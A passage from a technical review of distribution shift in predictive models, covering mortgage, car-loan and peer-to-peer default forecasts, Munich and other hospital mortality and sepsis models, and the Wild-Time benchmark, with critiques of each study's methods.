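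Error is the gap between predicted and actual defaults, as a percentage of actual defaults. An error of −50% means the model predicted half as many defaults as occurred, and +100% means it predicted twice as many. The results are for the logistic regression.

| Trained on | Tested on | Foresight | Error, purchase loans | Error, refinance loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
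| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2005 | 2015 | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2015 | 2005 | Yes | −74% | −55% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

The first row is the most striking because the two years are adjacent. The 2006 file has 734,438 purchase loans, and about 63,000 of them defaulted. With that many defaults, random variation between individual borrowers would explain an error of well under 1%. The rest of the 37% comes from differences between the years. The same method did much better in calmer times, when a model trained on 2012 purchase loans had errors between −20% and +5% for loans from 2013 to 2016.

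The last row weakens Rajan and colleagues' explanation. By 2009, hardly anyone was packaging mortgages into bonds without government backing, yet a model from that year still predicted far too many defaults for 2015.

All these errors concern calibration, and only for each year's total. Kiefer and Mayock chose not to measure ranking.

### Training on every other year

To test whether a mix of good and bad years would have helped, Kiefer and Mayock trained each model on all the years except one and tested it on the year they had left out. The table gives errors for purchase loans in five of the 13 years, and the average size of the error (ignoring its sign) across all 13. The random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, also had perfect foresight.

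| Year left out | Logistic regression, no foresight | Logistic regression, foresight | Random forest, foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +94% | −14% | +114% |
| 2007 | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2010 | +30% | +18% | +135% |
| 2013 | +84% | +9% | −51% |
| 2016 | +62% | +5% | −86% |
| Average size, all 13 years | 61% | 14% | 102% |

Training on a mix of years generally narrowed the logistic regression's range of errors. With foresight, its errors on purchase loans ranged from −90% to +166% when it was trained on a single year, and from −16% to +32% when it was trained on all the other years. Without foresight, mixing years removed the largest errors, but the rest still ranged from −55% to +112%. The model without foresight was trained on good and bad years but had no information about which kind was coming, so it always predicted something close to an average year.

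Errors were small only when a model had both many years of data and knowledge of the next two years. That knowledge was not enough by itself because, within a single year's loans, unemployment and house prices vary mainly from county to county, which is poor evidence about what happens when they change across the whole country.

For refinance loans, the benefit of foresight is doubtful. With foresight, the logistic regression's errors ranged from −79% to +563% and averaged about 101% in size, compared with 126% without foresight and 120% for the random forest. The errors for 2014 and 2015, +303% and +563%, were worse than any from training on a single year. In the results table, the 2006 error is the same to two decimal places with and without foresight, and so is the 2007 error. That looks like a copying mistake, so the refinance figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

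This test is also easier than the one a lender faces. It uses later loans to predict earlier ones, so the model for 2005 was trained on data from the crash. When 2007 was the missing year, the training data still contained loans from 2006 and 2008, whose first 24 months overlapped with those of the 2007 loans. The error of −4% therefore does not show that the model could have predicted a crash absent from its data. Testing that would require excluding all the crash years from the training data at once.

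### Why the random forest gained so little

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of loans and limited to a random selection of inputs at each split. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the method had little advantage here because it works best when many inputs are irrelevant, whereas mortgage files have few inputs and most of them are useful. Default risk also tends to rise steadily with the loan-to-value ratio and fall steadily with the credit score, a pattern that logistic regression handles well.

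Another likely reason is how they turned the trees' votes into a forecast. Defaults are rare, so they trained each of the 2,000 trees on 50,000 defaulted loans and 50,000 others. They predicted default for any loan where more than 70% of the trees voted for it, a cut-off they had tuned on loans from 2004, and added up the predicted defaults. For the logistic regression, they added up the predicted probabilities instead.

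If the share of votes is roughly the probability of default in the balanced data, a 70% vote corresponds to a real default risk of only about 8%. This follows from Bayes' rule, because about 3.8% of purchase loans from years other than 2007 defaulted, so balancing multiplies the odds of default by about 25. The forecast counts each loan above the 8% level as one default and each loan below it as zero. For 1,000 loans with a 12% risk each, it predicts 1,000 defaults, while adding the probabilities gives 120. For 1,000 loans with a 2% risk each, it predicts zero, while adding the probabilities gives 20.

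A rule like this would predict far too many defaults in bad years and far too few in good ones, which is the pattern in the table. For 2007, the forest classified about 37% of loans as defaults, an error of +216%. When trained on 2007 loans alone, it predicted 543 defaults among 2015 purchase loans, of which 9,619 defaulted. The logistic regression without foresight, trained on the same loans, predicted more than four times too many.

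Kiefer and Mayock report that the forest did even worse when they trained it on the unbalanced data, so balancing cannot be the whole explanation. But counting yes-or-no predictions is a poor way to estimate a default rate, whether or not the training data are balanced. Their result is good evidence against forecasting defaults this way, but much weaker evidence that flexible models in general perform worse when conditions change, because the two methods differed in how they produced a forecast as well as in flexibility.

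### Why the same down payment carried different risks

Economists have two main theories of mortgage default. In one, borrowers default when they have negative equity, meaning they owe more than the home is worth. In the other, they default when they have negative equity and also lose income. Lenders cannot observe either event in advance, so they use the loan-to-value ratio and similar inputs as substitutes.

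Kiefer and Mayock show with a simple linear model why this makes predictions unstable. Let $E$ equal 1 if the triggering event happens and 0 if not, and let $s$ be the year of the loan:

$$D=\beta_0+\beta_1E+\varepsilon,\qquad E=\delta_{0s}+\delta_{1s}x+\nu.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a slope of $\beta_1\delta_{1s}$ between the input $x$ and default $D$. This slope changes whenever $\delta_{1s}$ does, even if borrowers always respond to the event in the same way, so that $\beta_1$ is constant.

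Suppose two homes are each worth $200,000, one with a loan of $190,000 and the other with a loan of $120,000. If prices rise by 10%, neither owner owes more than the home is worth, and the difference in down payments hardly matters. If prices fall by 20%, the first owner owes $30,000 more than the home is worth, while the second still has $40,000 of equity.

Mortgage records do not follow a household's finances, so Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed US families since 1968. They took the two-yearly surveys from 1999 to 2017 and kept homeowners who had a mortgage and did not move between surveys. Among households surveyed from 1999 to 2003, those with a loan-to-value ratio 10 percentage points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to have negative equity two years later. The difference was 3.8 points for households surveyed in 2007,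 5.3 for 2009 and 1.5 for 2015.

By contrast, for a household spending 17% of its income on mortgage payments, the estimates from every survey gave a share of between 15% and 16% two years later. The survey evidence therefore points to house prices rather than a general breakdown in what loan files can predict.

Among households that took out a mortgage in 2007, the share with negative equity rose from 2% that year to 25% in 2009. However, this group had only 108 households, and the home values are owners' estimates. The survey analysis shows that the link between initial debt and negative equity changed, but doesn't measure how many defaults resulted.

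Kiefer and Mayock also invoke the Lucas critique, because people who expect house prices to rise may choose to borrow more or less than others. But the survey results can be explained without this effect, since falling prices change what a loan-to-value ratio predicts even if nobody borrows or repays differently.

Their estimates from the mortgage records fit the house-price explanation, after allowing for the overall default rate. The table shows the foresight version's estimated effects on the probability of default for purchase loans. The loan-to-value effect compares loans above 99% of the home's value with loans below 60%, and the credit-score effect compares scores above 800 with scores below 550.

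| Year of loan | Default rate | Loan-to-value effect | Credit-score effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | +7.5 points | −11.6 points |
| 2007 | 11.8% | +17.6 points | −36.0 points |
| 2009 | 3.8% | +2.7 points | −13.8 points |
| 2016 | 1.8% | +0.9 points | −4.8 points |

Kiefer and Mayock present the fall in the credit-score and loan-to-value effects between 2007 and 2016 as evidence of unstable relationships. Some of the fall is automatic, because effects measured in percentage points shrink when defaults become rarer. If every borrower's odds of default had fallen by the same factor, both effects would have shrunk about sixfold. The credit-score effect shrank not much more than that, 7.5-fold, but the loan-to-value effect shrank about twentyfold.

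The years 2004 and 2009 make a cleaner comparison because their default rates were almost the same. The credit-score effect was similar in both years, but the loan-to-value effect in 2009 was only about a third of its 2004 size. A lender that had only rescaled its old probabilities to the new default rate would still have misjudged borrowers with small down payments.

### Car loans in 2020: the opposite error

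Models trained on data from the mortgage boom predicted too few defaults in the crash, while models of car loans predicted too many in the pandemic. *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses data on 296,388 US car loans, recorded every six months between 2000 and 2025. The loans come from the same 5% sample of credit records that the New York and Boston Fed economists used.

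At each date a loan is current, delinquent (30 to 89 days late), in default, or closed without a default. For a loan in state $j$, the model estimates how the chance of moving to state $k$ compares with the chance of staying:

$$\ln\frac{p_{jk}}{p_{jj}}=x\beta_{jk}+z\gamma_{jk}.$$

Here $x$ describes the borrower and the loan, including the type of lender, and $z$ contains the past year's changes in state unemployment and house prices. Each extra point of unemployment growth multiplies the ratio by $e^{\gamma_{jk}}$. Fritsch and Prescott forecast two years ahead by chaining the transition probabilities for successive half-years.

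They estimated the model on data up to 2006, then re-estimated it every half-year, adding the new data and keeping the old. In the 2006 estimate, an extra point of unemployment growth raised the relative risk of a current loan going into default by about 16%. The figure was just under 10% just before the pandemic and about 3% after 2020. Because the effect multiplies with each point, a ten-point rise in unemployment would raise the relative risk about 4.4-fold under the 2006 estimate, 2.4-fold under the pre-pandemic estimate and 1.3-fold under the post-2020 estimate.

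With coefficients from before the pandemic, the model overstated defaults in 2020 and 2021 by 25%, or about one percentage point of all loans, even though Fritsch and Prescott gave it the actual path of unemployment and house prices. The error was largest for the riskiest borrowers in percentage points, but largest for the safest borrowers as a share of actual defaults.

The model's training data included the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, but no downturn in which the government replaced so much lost income. The 2007–2009 data helped a little, because they had already lowered the estimated effect of unemployment from 16%.

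Fritsch and Prescott also tested how much of the error came from the unemployment coefficient. Replacing all the December 2019 coefficients with those from June 2020 removed about two-thirds of the error. When they replaced all but the unemployment coefficient, the forecast fell about halfway between the original and the fully updated one. The unemployment coefficient therefore accounts for roughly a third of the original error, and the other coefficients for another third. The June 2020 coefficients were estimated using data from the first months of the pandemic, which a lender forecasting in December 2019 did not have.

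A simpler model that predicts default directly, ignoring early repayment and recovery from missed payments, overstated defaults by 34%, compared with 24% for the full model on this measure. A model that leaves closed loans in the pool keeps predicting defaults on them. In the data, more than 12% of current loans close without default in a typical half-year, and about 40% of delinquent loans become current again.

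Unemployment rose sharply in both the mortgage crash and the pandemic, but the models predicted too few defaults on mortgages from 2007 and too many on car loans in 2020. A lender cannot protect its forecasts against both errors by adding a fixed margin to predicted defaults, because the margin would have reduced the first error and increased the second.

### Was it forbearance, or a lasting change?

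Lenders let many borrowers postpone car payments in 2020, and this forbearance alone could have reduced recorded defaults. To check, Fritsch and Prescott compared the predicted default rates for all loans with those for loans that never entered forbearance. The rates were almost identical, so the researchers conclude that forbearance does not explain their findings.

That conclusion seems too strong. As they describe it, the check compares one set of predictions with another, so it mainly shows that borrowers who used forbearance did not have unusual predicted risk. A more direct check would compare predicted with actual defaults among loans that never entered forbearance. This would also be imperfect, because borrowers who did not ask for forbearance were probably in less trouble than others with similar records.

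Fritsch and Prescott also added a separate constant for 2020 and 2021 to absorb anything that affected all loans in those years alike. The unemployment coefficient still fell, but more slowly and to a slightly higher level than without the constant. They take this as evidence that the pandemic's effects on car loans have persisted.

The persistence may be partly due to the method, because each new estimate keeps all the earlier data, including the extreme months of 2020. Periods with large swings in unemployment provide most of the information about the slope, and few swings were as large as those of 2020. The extra constant does not solve this, because unemployment rose by different amounts in different states. If relief prevented defaults in the hardest-hit states, unemployment will still appear to have little effect on defaults when states are compared.

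So the 3% estimate may reflect the unusual conditions of 2020 more than car lending today. Re-estimating the model without 2020 and 2021 would help settle this, although unemployment has changed little since then. A bank that used the 3% estimate in a stress test would in effect be assuming that the next recession will bring similar relief.

### Shorter windows and evidence in favour of machine learning

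Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, reached a more reassuring result. They studied 591,400 personal loans of up to £25,000, with terms of one to five years, arranged between 2017 and 2021 by a British peer-to-peer platform, which matches borrowers with individual investors. They trained each model on six months of loans, tested it on the next three months, then moved both periods forward by three months and repeated the process.

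The study compared logistic regression with several machine-learning methods by AUROC. A random forest and XGBoost, a tree-based method similar to LightGBM, ranked borrowers best in most quarters. Before the pandemic, almost every method scored well above 0.70, and these two came close to 0.80 in several quarters.

The most important inputs also stayed much the same before and during the pandemic. A borrower's total debt ranked first in 75% of the test quarters and was always in the top three. Defaults were harder to predict on short loans than on long ones, especially during the pandemic. Rau and Shuaib argue that short loans have larger monthly payments relative to income, so a sudden loss of income does more damage, and the loan application contains no sign of the coming loss.

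These findings concern ranking and the relative importance of inputs, so they do not contradict the mortgage and car-loan results. For example, total debt can remain the best predictor of default even if the default rate doubles at every level of debt.

| Study | Shock | Training data | Outcome window | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiefer and Mayock | Housing crash and recovery | One year, or all other years | 24 months | Number of defaults |
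| Fritsch and Prescott | Pandemic with relief | All data up to the forecast | 24 months for the main forecast | Number of defaults |
| Rau and Shuaib | Pandemic with payment holidays | Latest six months | 9 months | Ranking and important inputs |

The frequent updating in the British study is also less realistic than it appears, because it uses outcomes that the platform would not yet have had. A loan counts as a default if the borrower is more than three months late within nine months of taking it out. To predict loans from January to March 2020, a model following the published scheme would learn from loans made between July and December 2019. The last of those loans did not reach nine months until September 2020, so the model would have learned from outcomes during the pandemic before predicting loans made at the start of the pandemic. In January 2020, the platform had complete outcomes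 only for loans made up to about March 2019.

Payment holidays also affected recorded defaults. Rau and Shuaib attribute a sharp fall, starting with loans from July 2019, to borrowers who paused their payments from March 2020. The nine-month window misses what happened to these borrowers later. Rau and Shuaib chose that window to have enough pandemic quarters to study, but it captures only about 30% of all defaults on the platform.

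Evidence from China favours machine learning more directly. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) used loans that a Chinese fintech company made between May and September 2017. A change in the rules for shadow banking (lending outside ordinary banks) then reduced the supply of credit. After this shock, a model using machine learning and non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models did.

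That comparison is between models, and the better one may still have become less accurate than before. The shock also differed from the others, because it made credit scarcer over a short period, whereas the housing crash destroyed home equity over years and the pandemic combined lost jobs with government payments. Since the studies differ in shock, horizon, updating and measure all at once, we cannot tell from them which difference explains the results. The measure probably matters, because both studies with clearly poor results counted defaults, while the British one mostly tested how well models ranked borrowers.

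### Working out what changed

When predictions go wrong, a lender needs to know whether its borrowers have changed or whether similar borrowers now carry different risks. In the first case reweighting old records can help, and in the second it cannot. One method is to swap the old and new ingredients of a prediction one at a time. Fritsch and Prescott used a version of this called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Let $x$ be borrower and loan characteristics, $z$ the state of the economy and $\theta$ the model's coefficients, with subscripts for 2019 and 2021. The change in the average prediction $p$ is then the sum of three parts:

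$$\begin{aligned}
\text{economy:}\quad & p(x_{21},z_{21};\theta_{21})-p(x_{21},z_{19};\theta_{21})\\
\text{borrowers:}\quad & p(x_{21},z_{19};\theta_{21})-p(x_{19},z_{19};\theta_{21})\\
\text{coefficients:}\quad & p(x_{19},z_{19};\theta_{21})-p(x_{19},z_{19};\theta_{19}).
\end{aligned}$$

They attribute 60–70% of the change to the economy, 20–30% to the coefficients and about 18% to the borrowers. Changing the order of the swaps can change these shares, but the other order they tried gave nearly the same result. They conclude that a changed mix of borrowers was not the main cause of the forecast errors.

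The share attributed to borrowers is small even though many of the loans were replaced. If 12% of current loans close every half-year, about 40% close within two years, so the new borrowers probably resembled the old ones in the characteristics the model uses. The other two shares are harder to interpret. Fritsch and Prescott attribute the economy's large share to the jump in unemployment, but their end date is December 2021, when US unemployment was already back to about 4%. The method also explains a change in predictions, not the gap between predictions and actual defaults.

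To measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, lenders often track the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. At each possible cut-off in the risk score, the lender calculates the share of defaulters above it and the share of repayers above it, and KS is the largest gap between the two. In the earlier example of three groups of 10,000 loans, with default rates of 1%, 3% and 8%, the riskiest group contains 67% of the defaulters and 32% of the repayers, so KS is 0.35.

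KS can fall without any change in $P(Y\mid X)$. If the lender now has 5,000 loans in the safest group, 20,000 in the middle and 5,000 in the riskiest, with the same default rates as before, KS drops to 0.22. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, but more of them now have a similar risk of default.

Suppose a lender's KS falls from 0.35 to 0.15 after a shock. If the lender weights the old loans in the three groups by 0.5, 2 and 0.5 to match the new mix, their KS is 0.22. The changed mix therefore accounts for 0.13 of the fall, and changed risks within the groups account for 0.07. Had the lender looked only at the overall KS, it might have replaced the model, even though most of the fall came from a narrower range of customers.

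Neither method can distinguish a real fall in risk from an apparent one caused by payment holidays. To tell them apart, a lender needs a second outcome that the relief did not affect, such as the payments on other debts that the New York Fed examined.

### Rejected applicants and lenders' reactions

All these studies use loans that lenders chose to make. Lenders change their standards in a crisis, often in ways the records only partly capture. In Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage data, the average credit score on refinance loans rose from 695 in 2007 to 745 in 2009. Over the same period, the share of purchase loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, rose from 11% to 48%.

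The models include both of these inputs, but lenders may also have begun to ask for steadier jobs or larger savings. Suppose half the applicants with a score of 680 have secure jobs and a 2% default risk, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 10% risk. A lender that approves everyone records a 6% default rate. If it then approves only those with secure jobs, the rate falls to 2% even though no applicant's risk has changed, and a model trained on the earlier loans predicts three times as many defaults as occur.

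The error reverses if the lender later relaxes its standards. A model trained on the stricter years would predict a 2% default rate for applicants whose average risk is 6%. Unless the file includes job security, analysts can't distinguish this change in standards from a change in the economy. Rau and Shuaib mention the same problem in Britain, where lenders tightened their criteria early in the pandemic and default rates on later loans stayed below their previous peak.

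Retrospective tests also leave out the effect of using the predictions. No lender used the models in the mortgage study to decide on loans. A bank that had acted on a forecast of many defaults in 2007 would have approved fewer people, charged others more and ended up with a different set of loans. To measure risk among the people it now rejects, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of them. To learn how that risk changes in a crisis, it would have to start sampling before the crisis and continue through it.

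## Tests across time on hospital data and public benchmarks

Hospital records avoid two problems of credit data. A hospital usually learns within weeks whether a patient survived an operation, regardless of how a model rated her risk. Researchers can therefore take a model trained before 2020, leave it unchanged and measure its errors through the pandemic. FICO and Instacart changed their systems during the crisis, so their results mix the effects of the new conditions with those of the changes.

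### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, studied patients who had non-cardiac surgery at a Munich university hospital between June 2014 and October 2021. They trained an XGBoost model and a deep neural network only on patients treated before April 2020. The models predicted death in hospital from what doctors knew before the operation, such as age, laboratory results and the planned procedure. AUPR below is the area under the precision-recall curve.

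| Period | Patients | Deaths | XGBoost AUROC | XGBoost AUPR | Neural network AUROC | Neural network AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 (tested on a random held-out part) | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.144 | 0.942 | 0.187 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.160 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.958 | 0.193 |
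| June–October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.899 | 0.145 |

Both models did worse in the first wave. XGBoost's AUROC had almost returned to its old level by the second wave without retraining. The neural network's AUROC kept moving up and down.

The hospital had postponed many planned operations, so monthly patient numbers were about 27% below their earlier average. Emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of cases. Among patients whom anaesthetists had graded on a five-point scale of illness, the share with grade 3 or 4 rose from 21% to 28%. Such a change can lower AUROC even if the risk for each type of patient stays the same. Healthy patients awaiting minor operations were the easiest to rank as safe, and many of their operations had been postponed. The KS statistic changed in a similar way in the earlier example of a lender whose customers became more alike.

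### How precision can halve while AUROC barely moves

XGBoost's AUROC fell by 0.037 in the first wave, but its AUPR fell by almost half. The falls can differ this much because deaths are rare.

One minus AUROC is the share of survivors whom the model ranks as higher risk than a patient who died, averaged over the deaths. It rose from 4.9% to 8.6%. With the first wave's 2,229 survivors, a doctor working down the list from the highest risk would meet 192 survivors before reaching the average patient who died, instead of 109. That is 75% more, although AUROC fell by only 0.037 on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

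Let $r$ be recall (the share of deaths that the model flags), $a$ the share of survivors that it flags, and $\pi$ the death rate. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+a(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1% of patients die and a model flags half of them, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% cuts precision from 34% to 14%. The same two-point rise at every level of recall would lower AUROC by only 0.02. If half of all patients died, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% would cut precision only from 98% to 94%.

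At the cut-off that Andonov and colleagues chose, the model flagged 10.6% of survivors in the first wave, up from 7.3%. This produced about 236 false alarms, compared with 163 at the old rate. The model also flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, so its precision was 6.7%.

AUPR also depends on how common the outcome is. Andonov and colleagues contrast their result with that of Duckworth and colleagues, who studied a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. That model's AUROC fell at the start of the pandemic, but its AUPR rose because admissions had become much more common. In Munich, the death rate stayed between 0.8% and 1.0%, so it explains little of the fall in AUPR there.

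### What 22 deaths can show

The published 95% interval for XGBoost's first-wave AUPR, 0.064 to 0.086, is too narrow. A standard formula gives this interval when the sample size is the number of patients, 2,251. The formula should use the number of deaths, because AUPR depends on where the deaths fall in the ranking. With 22 deaths, the interval is about 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the earlier value of 0.144. The interval for AUROC, 0.871 to 0.957, also includes its earlier value.

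The evidence for the rise in false alarms is stronger than the evidence for either of these declines, because it comes from more than 2,000 survivors. The interval for the share of survivors flagged was 7.0–7.6% before the pandemic and 9.4–12.0% in the first wave.

Small numbers also weaken the study's advice against retraining too early. Andonov and colleagues trained a second version of each model on data that included the first wave. They report that the second XGBoost model did worse than the original in the following months, with an AUPR of 0.052 instead of 0.150. However, it flagged 46% of the deaths, with an interval of 19% to 75%, which matches 6 deaths out of 13. The original model's figures for the same months fit the full 61 deaths, so the second model's test seems to have covered only a small part of the period. First-wave patients also made up only 2% of the second model's training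 data, and the researchers had retuned its settings, so the new patients may not have caused the difference.

### The same hospital with 269 models

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used the Munich records again, with a better comparison. They trained models on 102,666 cases from June 2014 to December 2019 and tested them on 4,802 cases from January to March 2020 and on the same 2,251 first-wave cases. Both test sets came after the training period and were only a few weeks apart, so ordinary ageing of the models could not easily explain a large difference between the results.

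They used software that automatically trains many models with different settings. It produced 269 models, and the table gives averages for four types of model and for all 269. Stacked models combine the predictions of several other models. The validation cases are a random fifth of the 2014–2019 data.

| Model type | Number | AUROC, validation | AUROC, Jan–Mar 2020 | AUROC, Apr–May 2020 | AUPR, validation | AUPR, Jan–Mar 2020 | AUPR, Apr–May 2020 |
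|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 198 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Neural network | 22 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Stacked | 14 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All models | 269 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Average AUPR fell by about two-thirds between the two test periods. But it had nearly doubled between the validation cases and the first test period, January to March, when there was no pandemic. That period included only 49 deaths, so some of the rise was probably chance. The second test result of 0.07 was about 40% lower than the validation result of 0.12.

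Kagerbauer and colleagues report that the declines were highly significant ($p<0.001$). Their test compares each model's score before and during the first wave, and treats the 269 models as independent evidence. But the models were all scored on the same 22 deaths, so if a few of those patients were unusually hard to predict, nearly every model would do worse. This is the same common-shock problem that affects loans, and training more models would not fix it because the number of deaths would stay the same.

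The table also compares a simple supervised model with flexible ones, a comparison missing from the French fraud data. Before the pandemic, the average XGBoost model had a higher AUPR than the logistic regression. In the first wave, the logistic regression was slightly ahead on both measures. This is some evidence that the flexible models' advantage did not carry over to new conditions, but it comes from one logistic regression and 22 deaths. By contrast, according to Andonov and colleagues' summary, earlier work on kidney injury by Davis and colleagues found that most logistic regressions deteriorated badly when the mix of patients changed, while neural networks held up relatively well.

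Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make models more robust in advance. They trained some on only the last six months of 2019, rescaled the numerical inputs of others, and gave less weight to older data in a third set. None of these methods prevented the decline. The weighting was not a fair trial of the usual approach, which makes older records count for less in training. As they describe it, they multiplied the patients' input values by the weight, so a 60-year-old treated halfway through the period would enter the data as a 30-year-old. All three methods used only records from before the pandemic, so none could add the conditions those records lacked.

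They think covariate shift was the most likely cause, because the distributions of many inputs had changed significantly. That shows that $P(X)$ changed, but not that $P(Y\mid X)$ stayed the same. They also see a sign of concept shift, because the best models in the first wave mostly relied on different inputs from the best models before it. Weighting the earlier patients to match the spring mix would have shown how much of the decline the change in patients could explain.

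Some of the changes had nothing to do with COVID-19. The share of cases missing an illness grade fell from 29% to 19.5%, and Andonov and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists began recording the grade more carefully when the pandemic began. But in the later study's data, the share was already down to 16% in January–March 2020. The models had an input for whether each value was missing, so a gradual change in record-keeping could also affect their predictions.

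### Two hospitals where ranking held

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found no such decline at two other German hospitals, a community hospital and one specialising in heart disease and diabetes. For each, they trained neural networks to predict delirium, acute kidney injury and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They used data up to 2017 for the community hospital and from 2017–2018 for the specialist one, then tested the models on each later year up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between years for any condition at either hospital.

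At the community hospital, however, the sepsis model produced more and more alerts.

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but alerts had risen by 45%. Even if the model had flagged every case, its precision would have fallen from 14% to under 10%. The drift was gradual and started before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the extra alerts probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record. At the specialist hospital, the sepsis model's alert rate hardly changed.

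They conclude that none of this affected the models' clinical usefulness, which they measured by net benefit. For a hospital that acts on any risk above $p$, this is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{N}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The cut-off for sepsis at the community hospital was 2.67%, which means one missed case counts as much as about 36 false alarms, so five more false alarms per 100 patients have little effect on net benefit. Staff who have to answer the alarms might give them more weight. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention another hospital that switched off its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

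Two features of the design may also have hidden a temporary decline. The figures are for whole calendar years, so a bad April and May would be averaged with ten other months. The models made their final predictions at the end of each stay, when the record could already contain signs of the illness, which would make these predictions easier to get right than early warnings. Several of the researchers, including the first two named, also worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which sells hospital software.

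### Slow change in intensive care

Researchers most often use hospital data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used its intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019, a period of ordinary change before COVID-19. They trained neural networks to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. Performance over time fell most for sepsis, where AUROC dropped by 0.090.

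They translated this into results for 100 new patients, of whom 11 would develop sepsis, with an alarm for any predicted risk above 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed cases among 11 | False alarms among 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
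| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

For every 1,000 patients, a model left unchanged for seven years or more therefore missed about nine more cases and raised about 70 more false alarms than its developers would have expected.

The fourth row comes from a method designed for distribution shift. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training, which ignores the dates of past records, with five alternatives that use them. One gives extra weight to whichever period has the largest errors. Another, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a way of combining the inputs that makes the same prediction rule best in every period. The other three try to make the network's transformed inputs or its predictions similar across periods. They can also use data from new patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

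All five methods performed about as well as ordinary training on the same years, some slightly better and others slightly worse. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods, the best setting usually gave the method almost no influence on training.

This is not very surprising, because a method that looks for relationships that stayed the same across 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016 can reject those that changed between these periods, but not one that was stable throughout and broke in 2020. Making the inputs look alike also does not correct for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the part of Ben-David's bound that a developer cannot measure without new labels.

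### Wild-Time

A benchmark is a fixed set of data and rules for comparing methods. Every method gets the same training records and the same test, so a difference in scores cannot come from one firm having easier customers or faster analysts than another.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five datasets with real dates and trained models on the earlier years. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, except for hospital deaths, where it gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The last column gives the best result from the alternatives to ordinary training, up to 12 for each task.

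| Task | Training years | Test years | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | Best alternative, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
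| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | Earlier part of 2007–2022 | Later part | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%. The six results for ordinary training give about 15%, or 11.5 points.

The last column makes the alternatives look better than they would in practice, because it shows whichever method scored best on each task after testing. Four different methods had the best results on the five tasks where any alternative helped. Elastic weight consolidation, which updates a model period by period while protecting the settings that mattered most for earlier data, was best for readmissions and research papers. But it scored 62 on deaths in hospital, about 11 points below ordinary training, and was 10 points below on satellite images. A developer would not have known in advance which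 tasks it would suit. The best alternative's five-point gain on deaths is also smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training's results, which was nine points over three runs.

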